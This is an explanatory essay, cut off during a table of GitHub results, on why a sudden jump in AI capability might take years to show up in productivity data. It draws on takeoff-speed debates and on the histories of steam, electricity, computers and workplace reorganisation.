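# Diffusion Lags and the Productivity J-Curve: Why a Jump in AI Capability May Be Slow to Appear in Economic Data

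## What is a missing-piece forecast, and why test it against economic data?

A missing-piece forecast is a prediction that artificial intelligence lacks one ingredient and will abruptly become more useful once someone adds it. Such forecasts come from a long debate about the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do. Some people in that debate expect steady progress, while others expect a capability jump, a rise in what AI systems can do that is large and sudden compared with the earlier trend. One prominent candidate for the missing ingredient is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from work after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls its absence a "huge huge problem".

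Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam, electricity and computers are the standard examples, and each took decades to raise measured productivity. One explanation is the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity is too low while firms build assets that the statistics miss, and too high once those assets start to raise output. A missing-piece forecast is therefore hard to check, because the obvious place to look for a jump in usefulness is the economic data, where it may be slow to appear.

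### Why one ingredient might matter so much

Most useful work needs several skills together. Someone who prepares a company's tax return has to find the receipts, read them, know the rules, notice that an invoice is missing and ask for it. A system that can do everything except notice missing invoices produces returns that are too unreliable to file.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, put this into a model where the qualities of the tasks multiply. (The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.) Write the quality of each step as a number between 0 and 1. A job with ten steps then has quality

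Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₀.

Suppose an AI system scores 0.95 on nine steps of a task and 0.1 on the tenth. The product of the scores is about 0.06, so the work is close to worthless. Raising the tenth score to 0.95 increases the product to about 0.60, more than nine times as high, while the average of the ten scores rises only about 10 per cent, from 0.865 to 0.95. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show the missing-piece argument, which is that a modest addition to a system's skills can greatly increase what those skills are good for.

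The arithmetic depends on two assumptions that forecasters tend to leave unstated. The first is that only one weak step remains. With two steps at 0.1, repairing one raises the product from below 0.01 to 0.06, a large proportional gain that still leaves the product low. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the same applies to the whole economy, where growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of the "weak links", which delays the large gains.

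The other condition is that no person can supply the missing skill. If a human does the tenth step with a 0.95 chance of success, the whole job already has a 0.60 chance, and a machine that learns the step saves only the human's time on it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a research group's survey of arguments for sudden progress, makes this point against the idea that a machine must replace a worker in one go. Drivers already let computers navigate for them, so self-driving cars will bring no jump in how well cars navigate. AI Impacts concedes that the point fails for some skills. A computer that thinks fast but cannot drive safely cannot make a human driver think faster. So a missing-piece forecast is most plausible where people cannot cheaply supply the missing skill, or where involving a person loses most of the machine's advantage.

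Even smooth improvement in AI can lead firms to automate in jumps. Gans and Goldfarb find that the decision to automate is discrete, and that a firm may have to automate several tasks together or not at all. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of indispensable steps. In their model, a firm may give AI a step that a person does better, because using a person would interrupt a run of steps that AI can otherwise do. The returns to better AI therefore need not rise steadily with its quality. Their data on existing automation fit the model, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. This supports the idea that tasks are linked, but it is not evidence that one missing piece is holding back all the rest.

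### Gears, secret sauce and thresholds

The wiki entry *Missing gear for intelligence* separates three versions of the argument, which differ in what they assume about the missing piece. In the first, it is a missing gear, meaning a small final piece. The entry quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist most associated with predictions of sudden progress, who observes that removing simple gears that make up 2 per cent of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2 per cent. In the second, it is a secret sauce, meaning a large conceptual breakthrough. The third, a payoff threshold, assumes nothing about the piece, only that a system just past the threshold is worth far more than one just short of it.

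In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom allows for a late insight of this kind. He treats the speed of progress as effort divided by the difficulty of making further gains. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, he thinks the difficulty could be very low if one last key insight arrives when much else is ready. A participant replied that this is conceivable but seems rare on a large scale, and that the same could be said of any project.

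Nuclear fission is the usual analogy for the threshold version. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one more, and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this analogy and adds the case of humans and chimpanzees, whose brains differ mainly in size but whose achievements differ enormously. It also acknowledges that nobody knows which change mattered in our ancestors, and that any of a dozen factors could turn out to be the missing piece for AI.

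These differences affect how a forecast can be checked. A secret sauce probably leaves a trace, such as a paper or a new type of model. A gear could arrive as a minor update that few people notice. The threshold version may involve only more of the existing ingredients, with no new one to find.

### The reply that a worse version comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who defines slow takeoff by how fast world output doubles, set out the main objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would affect the world almost as much. If both premises hold, AI's usefulness never jumps, because each system replaces one that was nearly as good.

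Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss the essay section by section. Christiano thinks secret sauces have not been common in the history of technology and sees no reason to expect more of them in AI. He answers the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful and will add whatever helps most as early as they can. He adds that developers have a financial incentive to build earlier systems, because if a final system is worth a huge investment, a cruder one six months earlier was probably worth half as much.

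Yudkowsky accepts that precursors will exist but denies that they will matter much. He argues that having 95 per cent of the technology does not guarantee even 10 per cent of the impact. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80 per cent slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. These are fair counterexamples to a rule that precursors always matter, but we can learn little from hand-picked examples about how often that rule fails. AI Impacts searched for single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress, and had verified only around five.

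AI Impacts also gives a reason why a jump in a technology's performance might hardly appear in economic data such as value for money. Suppose guns became a hundred times more valuable once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers who foresaw this would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so bullet speed would jump while value for money might hardly change. AI Impacts calls this argument theoretical and does not know how well supported it is. Nuclear weapons at least fit it, since they were a leap in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. The argument also assumes that someone sees the threshold coming, which will not happen if the missing piece is a surprise.

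### A test in three steps

In principle a missing-piece forecast is easy to test.

1. Date the arrival of the ingredient.
2. Measure how useful AI is before and after that date.
3. Compare the change with the earlier trend.

It is hard to date the arrival of a missing piece. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that today's chatbots rest on an architecture that researchers invented in 2017 and that matured in 2022. A tester who picks 2017 will look for a jump in different years than one who picks 2022. A fair test should therefore define in advance what counts as arrival.

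A good unit for this comparison, used by AI Impacts, is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. If a measure has been growing at 2 per cent a year and suddenly rises 10 per cent, the rise is worth nearly five years of progress. If the measure normally grows 10 per cent a year, the same rise is worth one year and doesn't count as a jump.

*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes how quickly AI capabilities improve from how quickly AI's impact on a domain grows, which depends much more on deployment decisions and bottlenecks. For example, an AI could be capable of readily automating 20 per cent of economic tasks without yet doing so. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems for AI, measure capability. A missing-piece forecast is a claim about usefulness, so it seems natural to measure impact instead, by looking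 at output.

### Why output and productivity are tempting

Output figures measure what customers, firms and governments spend money on, and they cover far more than any test set. They are also hard to game, because a developer can train a model on problems that resemble a benchmark but has little influence over the sales and working hours of millions of firms. A truly important ingredient should affect these figures. AI Impacts finds it hard to imagine an AI trait that revolutionises the economy without a sudden change in something people already measured, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

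Total output is a crude guide, since it rises whenever more people work. Economists therefore look at productivity, in two main forms. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth left over after growth in measured labour and capital is accounted for. In the usual formula,

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth,

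where α is capital's share of income, often about a third. Say output grows 3 per cent in a year, hours worked 1 per cent and the stock of machines and buildings 4 per cent. Labour productivity has grown about 2 per cent. TFP has grown 1 per cent, because the extra capital explains the rest. Since TFP is a remainder, every error in measuring output, labour or capital ends up in it.

Some versions of the forecast cannot be tested this way. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, partly because regulation and bureaucracy would keep earlier AI from transforming the economy. In his example, flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to cross-border trade and hiring in place, because they are not language barriers. No productivity figures from before that end could therefore count against his forecast. Output may also be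 a poor measure for detecting jumps, because even the Industrial Revolution is hard to find in British GDP. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* offers the smoothness of that GDP curve as support for Christiano, but it may instead reflect the limits of the measure.

### One firm, two lags and a gap

Even a forecast about ordinary commercial usefulness is subject to delays. For example, a bookkeeping office might have ten staff who together work 20,000 hours a year and bill $2 million, or $100 an hour. If an AI tool goes on sale in year 0 and the office buys it in year 1, the adoption lag (the time between a technology becoming available and coming into use) is one year.

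Little changes at first. Staff draft emails with the tool, but every client's file still passes through the same five people. In year 3 the owner reorganises the office, and staff spend a tenth of their hours redesigning how a file moves through it and learning the new routine. In year 4 the same ten people, working the same hours, bill $2.4 million. The payoff lag, the time between a technology coming into use and its users producing more with it, is three years. The two lags together make up the diffusion lag, here four years.

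Year 3 looks worse on paper than it was. The office spends a tenth of its hours developing a new way of working, so billings fall to $1.8 million and measured labour productivity falls to $90 an hour. The new routine will earn money for a long time, but the books record the staff time spent on it as wages, not as an asset, as they would a $200,000 machine. If the routine is worth the $200,000 of billings it displaced, the office really produced $2 million, or $100 an hour as before. The missing $200,000 is the measurement gap, the difference between what the economy produces, including unrecorded investment, and what the statistics record. The gap consists of production that has already happened but is left out of the figures, so it is not a delay like the lags.

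The office example also shows how a tester could make the opposite mistake. If a celebrated new ingredient came out in year 4, it would seem to have caused that year's jump in billings, even though the jump came from a tool from year 0 and a reorganisation from year 3.

Suppose a developer adds the missing ingredient and the productivity figures have not moved two years later. The forecast may have failed, or it may be too early to tell. Firms may not have bought the new system, may have bought it and changed nothing else, or may be halfway through a reorganisation that their accounts treat as a cost. Or the ingredient may not have done much. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that lack the capabilities for broad economic value.

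## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to raise productivity?

Steam made its largest contribution to British productivity about 80 years after James Watt patented his engine. Electricity took about 40 years from the first power stations to the surge in American factories. Computers took between 25 and 45 years, depending on which machine counts as the first. People who expect AI to appear slowly in economic data often cite numbers like these. The numbers are roughly right, but each includes both the years when the technology was too weak or too expensive to be worth buying and the years when firms were slow to use a machine that already worked. If an AI system were already capable and affordable when it was released, only the second kind of delay would apply.

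The table below uses British estimates for steam from Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004). For electricity, the shares of factory power come from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) and the productivity growth from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). Crafts derived the computer figures from work by the American economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. These figures don't include a share of users, so the table gives the share of business income earned by information and communications technology (ICT), meaning computers, software and telecoms equipment. That share is naturally small and isn't comparable with the shares of power.

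| Technology | First commercial use | How far it had spread | When productivity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1712 (Newcomen's mine pump); Watt's patent followed in 1769 | Share of steam, water and wind power: 21% in 1800, 47% in 1830, 90% in 1870, 98% in 1907 | Most in 1850–70, when steam added 0.41 percentage points a year |
| Electricity, US factories | 1882 (power on sale); 1883 (probable first factory motor) | Share of power for driving machinery: under 5% in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919, 78% in 1929 | 1919–29, when manufacturing TFP grew more than 5% a year |
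| Computers, US | 1951 (first business machines); the microprocessor followed in 1971 | ICT's share of business income: 3.3% in 1974–90, 5.3% in 1991–95, 6.3% in 1996–2001 | About 1995 to 2004; labour productivity growth went from 1.5% a year in 1991–95 to 2.4% in 1996–2001 |

### Steam

Crafts used growth accounting, which divides the growth of labour productivity among its causes. A type of machine can contribute because workers get more of it or because it gets cheaper and better. The first contribution is the machine's share of national income multiplied by the growth in the amount per worker. Between 1850 and 1870, income from factory and mine engines made up 1.2 per cent of national income and steam horsepower per worker grew 5.2 per cent a year, so extra engines added about 0.06 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06.

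The same calculation for 1760 to 1800, when Watt introduced his engine, shows that a technology can spread quickly for decades and still be too small a part of the economy to have much effect on productivity. Steam horsepower per worker was already growing 4.3 per cent a year, nearly as fast as in the 1850s. But income from steam engines was only 0.1 per cent of national income, so this growth added about 0.004 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

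Steam's role stayed small for so long because it was not yet good enough for most users. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost then fell to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Water power remained better value for many businesses, so mill owners who kept their water wheels were mostly making the right financial choice. Steam did not match water as a source of power until 1830. In the United States, steam did not become cheaper than water for manufacturers in most places until the 1850s.

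The main improvement was high-pressure steam. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and Watt's burned 12.5. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. Cornish tin mines used high pressure early because coal was very expensive there. In Lancashire, where coal was cheap and mills needed reliable power, high pressure was not profitable until engineers invented a better boiler in the early 1840s.

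Steam shipping depended on the same improvement. A steamship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but ships of that period burned so much coal that they had little room for cargo. As late as 1870, steam voyages longer than about 3,500 miles were uneconomic. By the 1890s, better engines and cheap steel had made steam voyages from Britain to the Far East profitable.

Railways raised productivity much sooner. The first major line opened in 1830, and Crafts estimates that railways added 0.16 percentage points to annual productivity growth in 1830–50 and 0.26 in 1850–70. Steam's contribution peaked in that second period, 20 to 40 years after the first line opened, and railways accounted for more than half of it. The 80-year figure for steam combines the effects of several inventions that shared a source of power.

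Even the 80-year figure is approximate. Crafts gives it in his text but says about a hundred years in his summary. If the count starts with Watt's patent in 1769, the peak period begins after 80 years and ends after a hundred. Starting with Newcomen's pump in 1712 would make the lag about 140 years. Crafts also leaves out spillovers, the gains businesses got from steam without paying for them. He thinks including them would probably make the late nineteenth century stand out even more.

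At its peak, steam added only 0.41 percentage points a year to British productivity growth. Output grew about 2.4 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873, and steam's contribution would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Economists calculated it long afterwards from figures for horsepower and coal costs.

### Electricity and the redesign of the factory

Electricity is the most famous case of a delayed payoff because the delay has a concrete explanation. Devine describes how factories worked before electricity. Small steam engines wasted fuel, so a factory usually had one large engine or water wheel, which turned iron or steel shafts hung from the ceiling along the whole length of each floor. Leather belts carried motion from these to smaller shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts passed through holes in the ceiling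 to the floors above, and fire could spread through the holes. The shafts and belts all turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This arrangement let a mill draw power from a river some miles away and used equipment its owners already understood, but the factory floor worked as it had before.

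In the 1890s, some firms began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors across perhaps 40 workshops. A workshop could now stop its motor when it had no work, or work late without turning every shaft in the plant. Firms could also put related machines together and build wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been awkward with one long shaft.

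Group drive, as engineers called this arrangement, typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. Fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so even a 25 per cent saving lowered total cost by less than 1 per cent. The energy savings that electrical salesmen first promised were therefore too small to produce a productivity boom.

The large gains came from unit drive, which put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts. Factories could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Overhead cranes could run where the belts had been, so workers spent less time lifting heavy pieces in and out of machines. Roofs no longer had to carry tons of rotating equipment, which made single-storey buildings and skylights easier to build. A breakdown stopped only one machine, and a firm could add a new building without halting work in the old one. The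 US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers that driving machinery with electric motors had raised output by 20 or 30 per cent, or even more, with the same floor space, machines and workers. Manufacturers gave such reports at engineers' meetings, where successes probably got more attention than failures, so the average gain may have been smaller. Still, the reports show that some factories became more productive almost two decades before gains appeared in the national figures.

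Most factories waited another 15 or 20 years to follow, for several good reasons. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler, but their speed was hard to vary. Toolmakers still built most machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range for unit drive. Electricity was also expensive or unavailable in many places. In 1909, 64 per cent of the motor capacity in factories ran on power that the factories generated themselves. By 1919, after power companies had built large steam turbines, 57 per cent ran on power bought from those companies.

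David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to old factory buildings. Factories designed for shafts and belts still worked, and replacing them early was not profitable. Many firms switched to unit drive only when they built new plants in the 1920s, a good decade for investment. A few switched much later, including a shoe factory in Maine that kept its electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

The gains were large when they reached the national figures. TFP in American manufacturing grew more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the following decade, as one would expect if electric factories got more work out of the same machines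 and buildings.

David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to changes in the labour market as well as to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe, more than a million people a year before 1914, stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. Hourly wages in industry, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. David and Wright think these changes and electrification reinforced each other, because reliable staff were more valuable in a tightly linked electric plant. No one knows how large the surge would have been if labour had stayed cheap while factories electrified.

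### Two challenges to the electricity story

Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, tested whether the American pattern holds elsewhere. Using data on manufacturers' use of electricity in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, they found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread. The gains varied widely between countries and industries, and they conclude that knowing a technology is general-purpose does little to predict growth. Electricity may still have mattered greatly in American factories, but the 40-year lag describes one country in one period, and a country can electrify without a measurable surge in productivity.

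The other challenge to the usual story of a long wait is evidence that electricity raised productivity quickly. *Powering Up Productivity*, by Martin Fiszbein and his co-authors, studied American industries county by county from 1890 to 1940. Some counties happened to be near early hydroelectric plants, and some industries had used a lot of energy before electricity came, so electricity should have helped those industries most in those counties. Labour productivity there did rise faster than elsewhere, and the gains were rapid and long-lasting. More capital per worker and changes in organisation also followed quickly.

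This is compatible with the national delay. In 1899 electricity drove less than 5 per cent of factory machinery. Even if every factory that electrified gained 25 per cent within a few years, those factories would have raised total manufacturing productivity by only about 1 per cent over a decade or more, too little to notice in the national figures. On this reading, the payoff lag was short for factories that had cheap electricity, and most of the 40 years was adoption lag. The Fiszbein results are also consistent with reorganisation being important, since the firms that gained quickly were also reorganising quickly.

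This distinction matters for a missing-piece forecast. If most of the delay comes before firms adopt the technology, a real jump in usefulness should be visible among early adopters years before it appears in GDP.

### Computers and Solow's paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American businesses had been buying computers for more than three decades, yet productivity had grown slowly since the early 1970s. The puzzle became known as Solow's paradox.

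The economic historian Paul David pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about dynamos, the machines that generate electric current. Factories had barely begun to electrify by then, and took two more decades to become half electrified. So the poor productivity figures of the 1980s did not prove that computers had failed.

About five years later, American productivity growth sped up, which seemed to fit David's comparison very well. Labour productivity growth rose by about 0.9 percentage points between 1991–95 and 1996–2001. In the figures Crafts uses, ICT's contribution rose by about the same amount, from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points a year. The faster growth faded after about 2004.

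Those figures support the comparison less well than they first appear to. ICT contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 1974–90, half of the total and more than steam contributed at its peak. Computers were therefore already adding to measured productivity growth when Solow made his remark, and the total was low because other sources of growth were weak. Crafts suggests that the true paradox may be how much people expected of the technology.

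The late-1990s gains also had different sources from those the electricity story would suggest. Of the 1.79 percentage points, 1.02 came from businesses installing more ICT equipment and 0.77 from the ICT industry becoming better at making it. TFP growth in the rest of the economy, where the benefits of reorganised offices and shops should appear, slowed from 0.61 to 0.47 per cent a year. Unless the figures missed assets that firms were building at the time, as the productivity J-curve implies, the boom owed at least as much to rapidly improving computers as to firms learning how to use them.

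Economists also disagree about how much of this to credit to ICT. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a computer that is twice as fast for the same price counts as a fall in price. Crafts estimates that this adds a little less than 0.2 percentage points a year to ICT's contribution compared with older methods. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued in his work on American railways that, without them, investors would have earned a normal return on something else, so only the TFP part of the railways' contribution was a true gain. Applying that rule to ICT lowers its contribution in 1996–2001 from 1.79 to 0.77 percentage points. The contribution still rises over time, but it explains well under half of the acceleration.

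### Have adoption lags become shorter?

Countries have adopted newer technologies faster than older ones, according to Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). Three histories are too few to establish such a trend, but their study covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with large differences between technologies and between countries.

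Comin and Hobijn measure their 45-year average lag from a technology's invention, so it can include years when there was nothing worth buying. The average also covers many poor countries that received technologies late, which makes it a bad guide to the United States or any other country where a technology first appears. But their lag ends when a country starts using the technology, so it leaves out the time needed to spread it widely and get more output from it. By this sort of measure, American factories adopted electricity in 1883, when almost none of the gains had arrived.

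The trend toward shorter adoption lags is good evidence that AI will reach most countries sooner than steam did, but weaker evidence about how long it will then take to raise productivity. Part of the trend may also reflect which technologies were studied, because a study like this can include a recent invention only once it has spread.

### How much of each lag was the technology still improving?

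When applying these histories to a missing-piece forecast, it helps to measure each lag from the point when the technology was good enough for ordinary users. This makes the lags much shorter. High-pressure engines became profitable in textile mills in the early 1840s, and the decades in which steam raised productivity most began around 1850. The real price of electricity from American power companies fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917, and manufacturing productivity began to grow rapidly in 1919. Both lags were therefore ten years or less.

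These short lags are probably underestimates. Historians judge when a technology became good enough partly by when people started buying it, so a date chosen this way will always fall shortly before the boom. A few manufacturers were already using unit drive before 1900. Measuring electricity's lag from then gives about 20 years, and some of that delay was simply slow adoption. Engineers were still debating group drive against unit drive in 1926.

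Improvement and adoption also drove each other, so no one can cleanly separate their effects. Power companies could build large, cheap turbines only if they had enough customers, and factories were among the best customers because they used electricity during the day, when few people needed lighting. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them free of charge. Faster adoption would have made electricity cheaper sooner. Similarly, toolmakers had little reason to redesign a lathe for electric motors until enough customers had such motors.

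How well these histories apply to AI depends on how useful AI becomes when the missing ingredient arrives. If the advance is like Watt's engine, real but still too expensive or unreliable for most uses, years of improvement would have to follow, and the long historical lags are a fair guide. If usefulness instead rises abruptly, there would be no decades of waiting for the equivalent of better boilers and cheaper current. Firms would still need time to buy the system and change how they work, which took between a few years and a few decades in the historical cases. The example of electricity would therefore be a poor explanation for 40 years of flat productivity after such a rise.

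Three cases, chosen for their success and dated in hindsight, are too few for anyone to work out the probability that AI's effects will appear within five years, or within thirty. The apparent shortening of the lag, from 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity and perhaps 25 for computers, depends on the starting dates. Railways reached their peak contribution 20 to 40 years after their first major line, about as fast as electricity or computers. The three technologies are also famous because they eventually transformed the economy, and one that looked equally promising but never did so would not be on the list. Other scholars have proposed much longer lists of general-purpose technologies, from the waterwheel to the laser, though David and Wright worry that history may be too short to contain so many revolutions.

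## Why does a better technology need other changes before it pays?

A new tool usually speeds up one part of a firm's work and leaves the rest unchanged. The firm's gain depends on how large that part is, whether anyone knows how to organise work around the tool, which other departments have to change with it, and how much longer the equipment and contracts it would replace will last. Any of these can delay the payoff, even if the tool works perfectly when it is released.

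### Bottlenecks in the rest of the workflow

Suppose a software team needs 100 hours to ship a new feature. It spends 40 hours writing code and 60 hours deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and releasing it. An AI tool then triples the speed of coding. Coding time falls to about 13 hours and the total to about 73, so the team ships 100/73, or about 1.36 times as many features as before. In general, if a task takes a share s of the total time and becomes k times faster, throughput rises by a factor of

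1 / (1 − s + s/k).

Even if coding took no time at all, the other 60 hours would limit the gain to 1.67 times.

Now suppose the team also halves the time for everything else, perhaps by automating its tests and dropping an approval meeting. A feature then takes about 43 hours, and the team ships 2.3 times as many as at the start. Without the AI tool, the same reorganisation would have cut the total only to 70 hours. So the same tool multiplies throughput by 1.62 in a team that has reorganised (70/43), but by only 1.36 in one that has not.

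If the team buys the tool in year 0 and reorganises in year 3, its throughput rises by a factor of 1.36 at first and by a further factor of 1.69 in year 3, although the AI has not changed.

This example assumes that the same people do every stage and can spend the hours they save on the next feature. In many firms, different people write and review code. If the reviewers are already busy all day, faster coding only lengthens their queue, and the firm ships nothing extra until it moves people into reviewing, hires more reviewers or reviews less.

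### Learning by trial

A firm may know that it has to reorganise without knowing how. French cotton spinners had this problem in the early nineteenth century. People had spun cotton at home, but the new machines needed water or other power and closer supervision, so owners had to build factories and bring workers into them. The machines were well known and several French suppliers sold them, but nobody had worked out how to run a mill.

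In *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020) collected surveys of individual French plants from around 1800 and the 1840s. They compared cotton spinning with metallurgy and paper milling, which also adopted new technologies in this period but, unlike cotton spinning, had operated in plants for centuries. Productivity in mechanised cotton mills rose 82 per cent between 1806 and 1840. It also rose 68 per cent in metallurgy and 33 per cent in paper, so the average rise in cotton is weak evidence that reorganisation mattered.

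Better evidence comes from which plants accounted for the growth. In metallurgy and paper, both good and bad plants became more productive. But early cotton mills varied enormously in productivity, and few of the worst ones improved. Most of the later growth came from those mills closing and more efficient new ones replacing them.

The early mills also differed in design almost at random. They varied in number of floors and in shape, from nearly square to long and thin. Later mills were much more alike. The economic historian Robert Allen wrote that the cotton mill "had to be invented as well as the spinning machinery". In the early period, newer mills were more productive than older ones, even after Juhász and colleagues allowed for their newer machines. If the main difficulty had been learning to operate the machines, the older mills, with their longer experience, should have been more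 productive.

The bookkeeping office described earlier eventually gained from its new tool, but many French mills never gained from their new technology. The industry as a whole did gain, but only as fast as owners could learn from each other, close bad mills and open better ones.

Knowledge of how to use AI may also spread between firms. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to track AI workers moving between American companies. Firms became more productive when they hired these workers from companies that had few layers of management and tended to experiment, but gained little when they hired from other companies. Most of that period predates today's AI systems, and the gains may instead reflect better firms attracting better recruits.

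### Departments that depend on each other

AT&T took about 60 years to automate the work of its telephone operators, who connected calls by hand and once made up more than half of its workforce. Inventors had developed automatic switches in the 1880s, but AT&T began replacing its operators only in the late 1910s and finished in the late 1970s.

James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied AT&T's delay in automating the work of its telephone operators in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2021). They found that nearly every other part of the company's business depended on how operators handled calls. Customers needed telephones with dials and had to learn to use them. Every line needed a number that a machine could process, and the company needed a new way to record calls for billing. AT&T had to adapt both the switches and the rest of the firm before automation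 could begin.

Feigenbaum and Gross also found that automatic switching was at first profitable only in larger markets, and that it spread as costs fell and service areas grew. Part of the 60 years was therefore like the wait for cheaper steam power, when the technology was not yet worth buying for many users. AT&T was also close to a monopoly, so a better-organised newcomer could not replace it as newcomers replaced the worst French mills.

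Much of AT&T's delay was an adoption lag, because it came before the company installed the switches. With AI, the same kind of dependence is more likely to cause a payoff lag. A firm can buy an AI assistant for its staff in an afternoon without changing its billing system or anything else, and then find that the assistant is of little use until those other things change.

### Equipment and contracts not yet worth scrapping

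A firm can be right to keep an old system even when a better one is available. Say an insurer's system for processing claims costs $60,000 a year to run. A new system built around AI would cost $50,000 a year to run, plus $30,000 a year to cover its purchase price. Switching would save $10,000 a year in running costs but add $30,000 a year for the purchase, so the insurer waits until the old system wears out.

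A new competitor has to buy a system whichever type it chooses. If buying the old type adds $30,000 a year, its total cost is $90,000 a year, compared with $80,000 for the AI system, so the competitor chooses AI. Old factory buildings delayed electrification for the same reason, since their owners had already paid for them. Contracts have a similar effect. An insurer with three years left on a contract with an outside call centre has to keep paying the centre even if an AI system could answer the calls.

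A large capability jump can shorten this delay. If the new system cost only $20,000 a year to run, its total cost would be $50,000, less than the running cost of the old one, and the insurer should switch immediately. But the insurer would still have to work out how to reorganise its claims department.

### Returns to computers over one year and over seven

If firms need time to make these other changes, computers should appear more valuable several years after a firm buys them than in the first year. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested this in *Computing Productivity* (2003), using data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They compared growth in each firm's stock of computers with growth in its productivity, first over single years and then over periods of up to seven years.

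Over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost, which is a normal return on an investment. Over five to seven years, their apparent contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the difference to complementary investments, such as new processes and training, which are slow and expensive to make. If they are right, the larger figure also includes the return on those investments, so it greatly overstates what a firm would gain by buying computers alone.

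This pattern, which comes from hundreds of firms, is what one would expect from a payoff lag of several years, but there are other possible explanations. Well-managed firms may both buy more computers and grow faster for unrelated reasons. Errors in measuring a firm's computers also tend to obscure one-year changes more than seven-year changes, so the estimated effect could rise with time even if the true effect did not.

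### From written code to released software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks around AI because developers adopted AI early and their work leaves a record at each stage. A developer writes lines of code in files, saves a set of changes as a "commit", and submits changes for others to review as a "pull request". When a version is ready for users, the developer publishes a "release".

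Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because someone from the same year might have used AI privately. The table gives their estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for tools that complete a line as the developer types and for agents that write and edit code under the developer's supervision.

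| Stage | Gain with autocomplete | Further gain with supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
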